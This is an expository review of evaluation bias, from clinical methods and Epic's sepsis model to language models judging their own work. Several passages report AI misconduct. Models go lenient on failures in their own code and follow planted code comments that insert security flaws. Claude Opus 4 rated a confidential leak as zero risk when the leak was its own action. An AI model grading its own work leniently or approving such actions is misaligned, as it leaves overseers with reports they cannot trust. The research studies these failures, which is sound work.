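Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, investigated why new methods do worse later. They took two methods for the same task, reproduced each paper's results, and then tested each method using the other paper's data, rival methods and measures of success. They did this with PINSPlus and NEMO, which sort cancer patients into subtypes, and with SFMEB and MBCdeg, which find genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another.

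| Method | With its authors' own test design | With the other paper's test design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly the best of four methods | Fourth at best among eight methods |
| NEMO | Best or close to it on every measure | Still the best |
| SFMEB | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worst in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good in most settings, very poor in some | Worst in 10 of 15 settings |

Nießl and colleagues then swapped the data, the rival methods and the measures one at a time. The choice of data made the biggest difference.

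PINSPlus shows how small that choice can be. Both teams used data from the same public cancer archive, and all ten cancer types in the NEMO paper also appear in the PINSPlus paper. On its own team's version of the data, PINSPlus found patient groups with significantly different survival for nine of those ten. It did much worse on the NEMO team's version, mainly because the two teams prepared the data differently. For one type of measurement, for example, the NEMO team kept only the 5,000 most variable measurements. The PINSPlus team may not have known that its results depended on such steps.

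NEMO's developers added their method to a comparison of existing methods that they had already published, so they had fixed most of the test before they had results for NEMO. Nießl and colleagues liken this to preregistration. NEMO was the only method that held up. A single case is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if methods fail to hold up because their developers choose the test along with the method.

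The experiment also revealed an error that SFMEB's authors had missed, even though it made their own work look less impressive. A default setting in the software they used sometimes produced wrong AUROC values. In their comparisons, the error affected only the rival methods, and correcting it increased SFMEB's lead.

### Other reasons for the drop

A method can do worse when other people test it because they are less skilled at using it. Nießl and colleagues ran PINSPlus on the new data with its original settings, and they acknowledge that its developers might have adjusted the data first. They faced the same problem with the other methods. If skill explains the difference, the developers' figures were accurate for an expert user and the later figures were accurate for a less expert user.

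A new test may also miss what a method is good at. SFMEB avoids normalisation, which puts samples on a common scale and can introduce errors. The SFMEB paper tested the method on data where normalisation is likely to go wrong, and the MBCdeg paper's simulations gave it less chance to benefit. Choosing data that suits the method is reasonable if the paper tells readers so.

Selective publication also favors lucky results. If researchers publish a method only when it does well on the data they tried, its later results will tend to be worse even if they ran every test fairly. Buchka and colleagues think this kind of selection is common in the field.

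All of these probably contribute to the 30-point gap that Buchka and colleagues found. Their data can't separate these causes, so shared assumptions may account for much less than 30 points. Nießl and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the choice of test, but they studied only four methods and ran all of them as outsiders.

A fairer experiment would let authors run their own methods on data that somebody else had chosen, as some research competitions already do. If a method still did worse than in its authors' paper, lack of skill couldn't be the reason. But the lower score that less expert people get may be more useful to someone deciding whether to use the method, since most users aren't experts in it either.

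### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic, an American company that makes patient-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, one of the most widely used prediction models in American medicine. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, independent evaluations found that the first version performed poorly.

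*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the sepsis model's first version with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good. None of these evaluators had built the model, so involvement can't explain why their results differed. A gap between a developer's figure and one hospital's is therefore weak evidence that the developer was biased.

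Part of the spread probably comes from differences between hospitals' patients and record-keeping. Evaluators also make different choices. The definition of sepsis they choose changes which patients count as cases. Some score the model once per patient, for example by the highest risk it gave during the stay, while others score every prediction. A model that raises the alarm only after doctors have begun treatment could score well by the first method and still be of little use on a ward.

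Shared assumptions may still have played a part. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, which works only if the signs of sepsis appear in much the same way in each hospital's records. A developer who tests such a model on records like those it learned from can't discover that the signs appear differently elsewhere.

Epic released a second version in November 2022 that trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Local training may explain some of the improvement, but Epic had also changed the type of model.

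The validation also found that most alerts were likely to burden staff, because so few were correct. A model can have this problem even with a high AUROC. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model catches 40 of them but raises a false alarm for 10% of the patients without it. Staff would receive 135 alerts, 95 of them false. A developer who looked only at AUROC would miss this problem, and so would an outsider who copied the developer's choice of measure.

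### Scores that AI developers report

Developers of language models usually publish their models' test scores alongside those of rival models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. In eight, they had run the rival models themselves under the same conditions as their own models. Only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party.

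Scores copied from earlier tests can mislead because the original testers may have used different instructions or settings, so a difference in scores may have little to do with the models. Running every model under one set-up solves that problem, but it means the developer also tests its rivals' models. The developer's engineers may then investigate a low score for their own model but accept one for a rival, the imbalance that Buchka and colleagues described.

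*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each published score according to whether the developer, a third party or both together produced it, and flagging scores that only the developer has reported. This would help readers decide which scores to treat with caution, but it wouldn't show how far off they are. To measure that, an outsider would have to run the same version of the model on the same questions, with the same instructions, tools and number of attempts.

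If the outsider's score then matched the developer's, readers could trust that the developer had run the test properly, but they still wouldn't know whether it was the right test. An outsider who reran the shop programmer's three tests would also get three passes. To find the fault, the outsider would have to go back to the delivery rule and work out the totals independently.

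## Language models prefer text they wrote

Essays, summaries and medical advice have no single correct answer to check against, so developers who need thousands of them graded often use a language model as the judge. The judge may be the same model that wrote some of the texts. Researchers have repeatedly found that models tend to rate their own text higher than other judges do.

Researchers usually test for this self-preference in a fresh session and don't tell the judge who wrote each text, which distinguishes it from self-attribution bias.

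### Measuring self-preference

The obvious test is to count how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's. But a model that writes better answers than its rivals ought to pick its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge. Several models answer a question, and then each of them ranks all the answers, with 1 as the best. For each answer, the researchers calculate:

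rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges give an answer an average rank of 4.5 and the model that wrote it ranks it at 3.3, the bias is 1.2 places. A positive figure means the model favours its own answer. Differences in quality cancel out because every judge ranks the same text.

Ranking the answers also removes the effect of general leniency, which doesn't change their order, and leaves a preference for some answers over others. A stricter pass mark can't correct that preference when a judge compares its own text with other models' text, because the mark would be too strict for the other models. If the judge grades only its own text, self-preference works much like leniency, and a stricter mark may help.

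### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 clinical questions that American doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Two models each came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, shown without model names and in random order. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, then ranked them.

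All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (margin of error 1.18 to 1.26). The ranks in the table's first two columns are calculated from the paper's average ranks and rank biases.

| Model | Average rank from the other seven judges | Average rank from itself | Rank bias | Own score minus the others' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
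| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but most of this preference was deserved, because the other judges also tended to put that answer first or second. The two Qwen models rarely ranked themselves first, but they placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, so counting wins would not reveal their favouritism.

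Rank bias is also a flawed measure for models that other judges already rank near the top. The other judges gave Opus an average rank of 2.0, so its rank bias could be at most about one place, and it came very close to that limit. GPT-5.6 Sol could have risen by almost four places, so comparing the two understates how strongly Opus favours itself.

The scores in the last column would have led to different conclusions. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of the others, but it scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, so on scores alone it would seem to underrate them. It was probably a strict scorer in general.

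The researchers also had each model play a doctor in 200 simulated consultations. Here the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

The study has no independent measure of which answers were best, because the doctors' review was still incomplete, so a model that disagrees with the other seven could be right. But Sol, Terra and Opus can't all be right, because each gave its own answers an average rank better than 2, and three models can't all have written the best answer to most questions.

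Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found the same pattern in image captioning. They had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score their own and each other's captions. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 favoured their own.

### Grading against explicit criteria

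A judge has more freedom when deciding which answer is better overall than when checking whether a text contains a comma, so one might expect a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, to remove most of the bias.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models on tasks where a computer can check every criterion. They measured each judge's miss rate, which is the share of failed criteria that the judge marked as met. They divided each judge's miss rate on its own answers by its average miss rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

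For one set of tasks, the criteria were hidden tests for computer programs. The judge had to say whether a program would pass each test.

| Judge | Miss rate on its own programs | Average miss rate on unrelated models' programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
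| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it had by far the highest ratio. Someone who chose it for its accuracy would get very accurate reviews of other models' programs but much less accurate reviews of its own.

A low ratio doesn't make a judge good either. Llama 4 Maverick missed most failures no matter who wrote the program. Qwen 3 235B missed few failures, but only 65% of its verdicts were correct, so it must have rejected a lot of working code.

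The figure of 20 probably has a wider margin of error than the 17 to 25 that Pombal and colleagues calculated. GPT-5 failed only 337 tests, and they treated those tests as independent. Several tests can belong to the same program, so one misjudged program could produce many misses at once.

The effect was much weaker on simple writing instructions, such as a ban on commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. General leniency was often the bigger problem. Gemma 3 4B marked as met 141 of the 143 instructions it had failed, and it was almost as lenient with other models.

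The researchers also used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by people. Some of the criteria are matters of opinion, such as whether the tone was right. GPT-5 scored its own answers more generously than other models' answers, by more than 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B did so by nearly 11. These differences could reorder a published ranking of models. The two Llama judges scored their own answers more strictly than others'.

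HealthBench has no answer key, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges from different model families. This probably hides some self-preference, because a judge's own family has a vote on what counts as correct. When they removed that vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

Rubrics do seem better than asking a judge to choose between two answers. On the writing instructions, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when the judge compared answers in pairs, but asking for a single score worked about as well as a rubric. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, the judges' average bias was 1.22 places with criteria and 1.26 without.

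### Are the model's answers really better?

A language model sometimes prefers its own answer because that answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues separated these cases from unjustified self-preference by using mathematics, programming and factual questions with known answers. When a model judging two answers had written the objectively worse one, it still tended to choose its own.

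The rubric study supports this, because it counted only criteria that the work had failed. GPT-5 may well write better programs than its rivals, but that wouldn't justify marking a failed test as passed.

But better models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. GPT-5's failures were mostly on programs that all the judges found difficult. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. In the easiest group, GPT-5 missed none of its own failures. So difficulty explains part of the gap, but not most of it.

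### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that a model may also favour text because it recognises the text as its own. They had models compare summaries of news articles and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

Pombal and colleagues tested the link by asking nine judges whether they had written each output. For computer programs, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge recognised its own work and 0.72 when it didn't, so judges were stricter than usual with their own programs when they took them for someone else's. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and smaller still on writing instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

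This fits the theory but doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A judge might label a program as its own because the program looks typical and correct, and pass it for the same reason. If recognition caused the preference, telling judges who wrote each answer should strengthen the bias, but in the medical study, naming the writers weakened it slightly.

### Familiar wording

A model could also favour text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which they calculate from the probability the model gives to each word, or part of a word, as it reads the text:

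perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that appeared. The perplexity is 2 if every word had a probability of one half, and 10 if every word had a probability of one tenth. Low perplexity means the text was easy for that particular model to predict.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that LLM judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. Koyama and colleagues explain why this would lead to self-preference. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability. It still assigns them high probability when it reads the text, so its own writing has low perplexity whether or not the model recognises it.

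If predictability fully explained the preference, a judge should treat its own text and equally predictable text by others the same way. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. The preference disappeared for writing instructions (a ratio of 0.94) and was tiny on HealthBench (1.03). For programs it remained at 1.48, although the margin of error ran from 1.10 to 2.61.

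Familiarity may therefore be enough to explain the preference in prose, but probably not in code. The test provides little evidence about less predictable text, because the judges rarely produced it.

A model may also judge by the same opinions it writes from, a simpler possibility that neither theory covers. Suppose one model has learned from its training data to recommend a certain drug as the best first treatment, and the other seven have learned to recommend a different one. The first model will recommend its drug in its own answer and give high marks to any other answer that does the same. The rank bias can't distinguish this from a preference for its own style. For someone trying to find errors, shared opinions are arguably worse than a style preference, because the judge will approve the mistakes it tends to make.

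### Weak judges and hard questions

The strongest challenge to this research concerns how earlier studies counted self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out that a judge that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to recognise the right answer. If it then picks its own wrong answer, it might be guessing rather than favouring its own text.

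Their remedy is to check how often the judge picks a wrong answer that another model wrote. Suppose a judge got ten questions wrong. For each one, it compares its own wrong answer with a correct answer from a second model, and it picks its own five times. Earlier studies would have reported 50% self-preference. The check replaces the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and keeps the same correct answer. If the judge picks the third model's wrong answer four times, it makes this mistake 40% of the time even when the answer isn't its own, so only the remaining 10 percentage points can be self-preference.

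Roytburg and colleagues applied this evaluator-quality baseline to the methods of four earlier papers. The results were damaging:

- In their reruns, only about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline.
- The preference remained statistically significant in 28 of 54 tests, each of which covered one judge on one dataset. This is the 51% in the paper's abstract.
- In the news summary task from Panickssery and colleagues, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to pick their own inferior summary than another model's.

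The first figure is easy to misread, because a judge that tossed a coin would have scored 50% on the old measure, so subtracting a baseline was bound to lower the score a lot. Some models still showed a large preference for their own answers after the subtraction. Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 54% of the time, which was 20 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge questions, the difference was 23 points. Smaller models often showed no difference.

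The reversal for news summaries is also less certain than the results for mathematics, because two summaries can lose to the same rival by different margins, while a wrong number is simply wrong. The researchers matched summaries only by whether each had lost to the same rival, as decided by GPT-5. If the substitute summaries were better than the judge's own, the judge would have been right to pick them more often.

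They did test whether their matching was fair. When they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar, though less precise. This is evidence against the idea that judges merely reward answers they agree with, since both wrong answers agreed with the judge equally.

The objection also applies to some of the medical results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give each an average rank of 4.5. Random errors therefore pull rankings towards the middle, and a poor judge whose own answers belong near the bottom will seem to favour them. This could explain all of the 0.32 places by which Qwen 3.8 27B seemed to favour its own answers. It can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because random errors wouldn't raise an average rank from 4.7 to 1.7. Random errors would have made Claude Opus 5's own answers look worse.

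Pombal and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5, using only tests that both GPT-5 and another model had failed. GPT-5 missed its own failures 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. The margins of error are very wide, but even the lowest plausible value is about 3 times.

The baseline therefore removes much of the evidence for self-preference in small and older models, but less of it in large ones. Self-preference remains a problem in the large models that developers are most likely to use as judges.

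Having the judge reason longer doesn't reliably help. Chen and colleagues reported that it reduced the preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results after applying their baseline, including increases for several Qwen models. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort on writing instructions, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63, as it became better at spotting failures mainly in other models' work.

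### Models that mark themselves down

Not all models prefer their own text. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equal. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted only the cases where it picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often the judge picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

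Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

A bias score near zero doesn't always mean that a model judges impartially. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero because it mostly responded to which answer came first and hardly ever picked the same answer in both orders.

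It seems doubtful that Yang and colleagues' baseline removes a judge's general style preferences, as they argue. If a model writes short answers but prefers long ones, that preference averages out when it compares two other models' answers, since either may be longer. When it compares its own answer with another model's, its own is usually shorter and tends to lose. The model would then appear biased against its own answers even though authorship played no part. The same flaw could make a model that both writes and prefers long answers appear to favour itself.

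The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself in this study, where the prompts were everyday questions such as how to clean a showerhead. But it missed failures in its own programs 1.8 times as often as in unrelated models' programs. A developer who measures a judge's self-preference on one kind of work can't assume the figure holds for another.

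### Preference for related models

Companies often release several models that share training data and methods. If a model favours its own text because of its style or the opinions in it, it should also favour text from these related models. Using one of them as the judge would then do little to reduce the bias.

In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show whether models also favor answers from their sister models. Combining it with the published figure for single models, 1.22 places, gives an estimate. On average, sister models ranked an answer about 1.16 places higher than unrelated judges did, nearly as large a bias as the roughly 1.39 places for the model that wrote it.

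The rubric study found a weaker family effect for GPT-5 on programs. The published family ratio of 11.9 fits the paper's other figures only if it includes GPT-5's verdicts on its own programs. In a direct comparison, GPT-5 missed its own failures about 5.5 times as often as those of GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI. Its miss rate for GPT-oss-120B was therefore roughly 7%, nearly four times its rate for unrelated models but far below the 38% for its own programs.

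Koyama and colleagues found that some related image-captioning models, including the LLaVA family, prefer each other's captions. They suggest that shared components and overlapping training data may be responsible. This overlap could also cause related models to make correlated errors, which would be a problem even if they did not favour each other's style.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) offers a cleaner test of whether models prefer text from their own family, because none of the judges had written the text they compared. Large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compared writing advice from smaller models in the same three families. The Gemma judge chose its own family's advice 3.8 percentage points more often than the other two judges did, and the Llama judge chose its family's advice 2.6 points more often. The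 Qwen judge chose its family's advice 2.8 points less often than the other two did.

These differences are small, and with only three judges, each result depends heavily on the preferences of the other two. Still, they show that a developer shouldn't subtract a standard amount whenever a judge and a writer come from the same family, since that correction would have increased the Qwen judge's error.

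## Language models go easier on work in the same conversation

Models tend to rate a patch higher in the conversation where they wrote it than in a fresh session. For a developer who wants a coding agent to check its own patch, asking in the same conversation is convenient and takes less computation, because the system can reuse its processing of the earlier text.

Researchers separate this self-attribution bias from self-preference by having the same judge rate the same text and changing only where the text appears in the conversation. A gap between the two ratings therefore can't come from differences in the text's quality or the judge's strictness.

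### Three ways to ask for a rating

Khullar and colleagues compared three formats:

- In the baseline, the patch appears in a user turn of a fresh session, as a proposal from an unnamed source.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.

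The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though the paper lists eleven. In one task, models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, the benchmark on which the SWE-bench versions described earlier are based, and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers chose problems that an older model had failed, so that wrong patches would be common, and checked the patches with the official tests.

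In another task, the researchers hid comments in the code that looked like instructions from the project's maintainers. Following them produced a security flaw, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comments, then asked models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. They also had models rate the risk of actions on a computer, such as answering a scam email or sending confidential documents to an outsider.

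On correctness, AUROC fell from 0.99 at baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. So out of 100 random pairs of a passing and a failing patch, the baseline ratings would put about one pair in the wrong order, and the same-turn ratings about 11.

The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. In the text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge, but according to a chart caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them for comparison. The caption is more plausible because only GPT-5 could judge those patches as its own work.

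AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, and a stricter pass mark can't fully correct that. The limits of the scale may have contributed. A correct patch that already scores 9 out of 10 has little room to rise, while a faulty one that scores 4 has plenty, so a judge that was equally lenient towards both would still narrow the gap between their scores.

The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high, since the reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested in fresh sessions did barely better than chance. The jobs here may have been easier, or the models may have seen the real fixes during training. Asking in the same conversation might reduce discrimination less on harder work, because a reviewer that starts near chance has little of it to lose.

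The effect on approvals was larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with a planted security flaw when the patch was presented as its own work. The paper doesn't name the model behind this figure. The ratio is also hard to interpret without a starting rate, because a rise from 1% to 5% matters much less than a rise from 15% to 75%.

Some individual ratings reversed completely. In a simulated company mailbox, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh session, but a 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

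### Testing a reviewer on someone else's work

A test is *on-policy* when the model judges work it has just produced, and *off-policy* when it judges a fixed set of items from another source, such as a person or another model. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Off-policy tests are convenient because a developer can collect and label the items once, then use them to test every reviewer.

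An off-policy test can look like self-review if the developer inserts another model's patch into an assistant turn, as though the reviewer had written it. When Khullar and colleagues did this, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that asking for a review in the same conversation does no harm.

Suppose a developer tests a reviewer on 100 faulty patches from another model. Five score 7 or more, and another 15 score 5 or 6. The developer sets the pass mark at 7 and expects a miss rate of 5%. In use, the reviewer judges its own patches and rates the faulty ones two points higher. Those 15 would pass too, so the miss rate would be 20%.

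If the chart caption is right, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the 0.99 and GPT-5 the 0.89, which weakens the comparison because the judge changed along with the origin of the patches. But the researchers also had many pairs of models judge each other's code, and the bias was strongest when the judge and the writer were the same model. If the prompt's wording had caused the higher ratings, ratings of other models' patches should have risen about as much.

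Where a text appears in the conversation seems to matter most when the model also wrote it. The model may recognise its own text or find it easy to predict, as in the research on self-preference. Researchers measure this bias and self-preference separately, but the two may share a cause.

The bias sometimes appears in off-policy tests too, as when ratings shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. For essays about ethical dilemmas, the direction of the shift depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged an essay 0.74 points more favourably on a ten-point scale when it appeared as the model's own, while Gemma 3 27B judged it 2.42 points less favourably. Seven of the ten models in that ranking became harsher on average. The evidence for a general bias is therefore much stronger for code that models wrote themselves than for text that someone else put in their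 turn.

### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

The bias doesn't seem to come from knowing who wrote a patch. In fresh sessions, Khullar and colleagues told each model that it had written an unsafe patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about authorship. A given model's average ratings usually stayed within about half a point across these conditions. Ratings of risk fell much further when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn.

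Removing a sentence such as "you wrote this" from a review request will therefore do little if the patch stays in the same conversation.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated the security of its code didn't consistently reduce the bias either, though the bias did weaken in some cases. The researchers suggest that a long stretch of reasoning makes the interaction less like a model judging what it has just written.

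### Models that can see their first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied a simpler decision. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave a final answer after receiving advice that supposedly came from another model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

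Over 2,000 questions in each condition, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer 42.6% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible.

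The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to each option. With blank advice, its final confidence was almost exactly right on average when its first answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high when that answer was visible. Seeing its first answer gave Gemma no new evidence about the city.

Simple copying doesn't explain this. In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the wrong answers but only 8.8% of the correct ones, so its answers still depended on the question. Even so, it left about a quarter of the wrong answers in place on a task it could otherwise do perfectly.

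Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

The two experiments on stated authorship changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Khullar and colleagues told models that a patch in the user's turn was their own, and this didn't create the bias. Kumaran and colleagues removed the bias by telling Gemma that an answer it could see in the conversation was not its own. Perhaps a model treats an earlier assistant turn as its own unless something contradicts that. Kumaran and colleagues also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have encouraged it to reconsider.

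A developer who has to keep the review in the same conversation could try attributing the work to another model. The evidence for this comes from one small model choosing between two numbers, so it may not work for code.

### Errors that models leave in their own answers

In these experiments, researchers asked the model to judge or reconsider its work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) examined whether models correct a mistake without being asked. Tsui inserted the same error, such as answering 1 + 1 with 3, into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished response. The model replied when the error was in the user's message, and could either continue or stop when it was in its own response.

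Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own response ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer on 99.7% of very easy questions when the error was in the user's message, but on only 42.7% when the error was in its own response. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. A model that corrected errors equally often in both places would have a blind spot of 0.

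The average across 14 open-weight, non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4% across the three sets of questions. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors, because they did so when the user appeared to have made them.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples. In several widely used collections, most examples contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had a small or even negative blind spot.

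Tsui also looked for a difference in two small models' internal activity between errors in the user's turn and errors in the model's own. When he shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the pattern seen when the error is the user's, its success rate on school mathematics rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error really was in the user's message. This is good evidence that whose turn contains the error affects whether the model uses knowledge it already has. But a user's message also ends before the model starts its reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of who seems to be speaking from the effect of starting a new reply.

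*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) examines why generating text makes a model less able to detect an error in it. In Tsui's main experiment, though, having an error in their response was enough to make models less able to detect it, even though they hadn't generated it.

That makes it harder to explain why Khullar and colleagues found so little bias when they inserted another model's code into an assistant turn. A likely reason is that they asked directly for a rating. A request to check the work may prompt the model to reconsider, as the word "Wait" does, and remove the part of the problem that comes from not checking. That would leave a smaller bias in favor of text the model actually wrote.

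Tsui inserted errors that the models could usually correct, to isolate the effect of position, so the 64.5% figure also doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in normal use. Three small models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases when a user's message showed them errors they had actually made and left uncorrected.

He treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A reviewer only needs to notice a mistake, and a model might do that even when it can't solve the problem. But the low figures suggest that fresh sessions have limits, because moving work out of the conversation can't help a model catch an error that it doesn't understand.

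### Is this escalation of commitment?

A model that defends its earlier answer resembles a person who keeps funding a failing project. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested this comparison by repeating Staw's investment experiment with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

After bad results, o4-mini gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the new $20 million if it had made the first decision itself, and $5.18 million if it had inherited that decision. Responsibility for the first decision slightly reduced the amount it gave, the reverse of Staw's result. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases.

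The two conditions differed in more than who had made the decision. The prompt told the responsible model that managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. The other model played a new executive hired because the company was unhappy with the previous one. Both details could affect how much money the model moved. Staw's experiment is also famous, so o4-mini was probably trained on descriptions of it and may have learned which response counts as a mistake.

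The same paper reports a very different result when two copies of a model exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. They escalated in 99.2% of 251 runs when they were equals, but in 46.2% of 249 runs when one copy made the decision and the other only advised.

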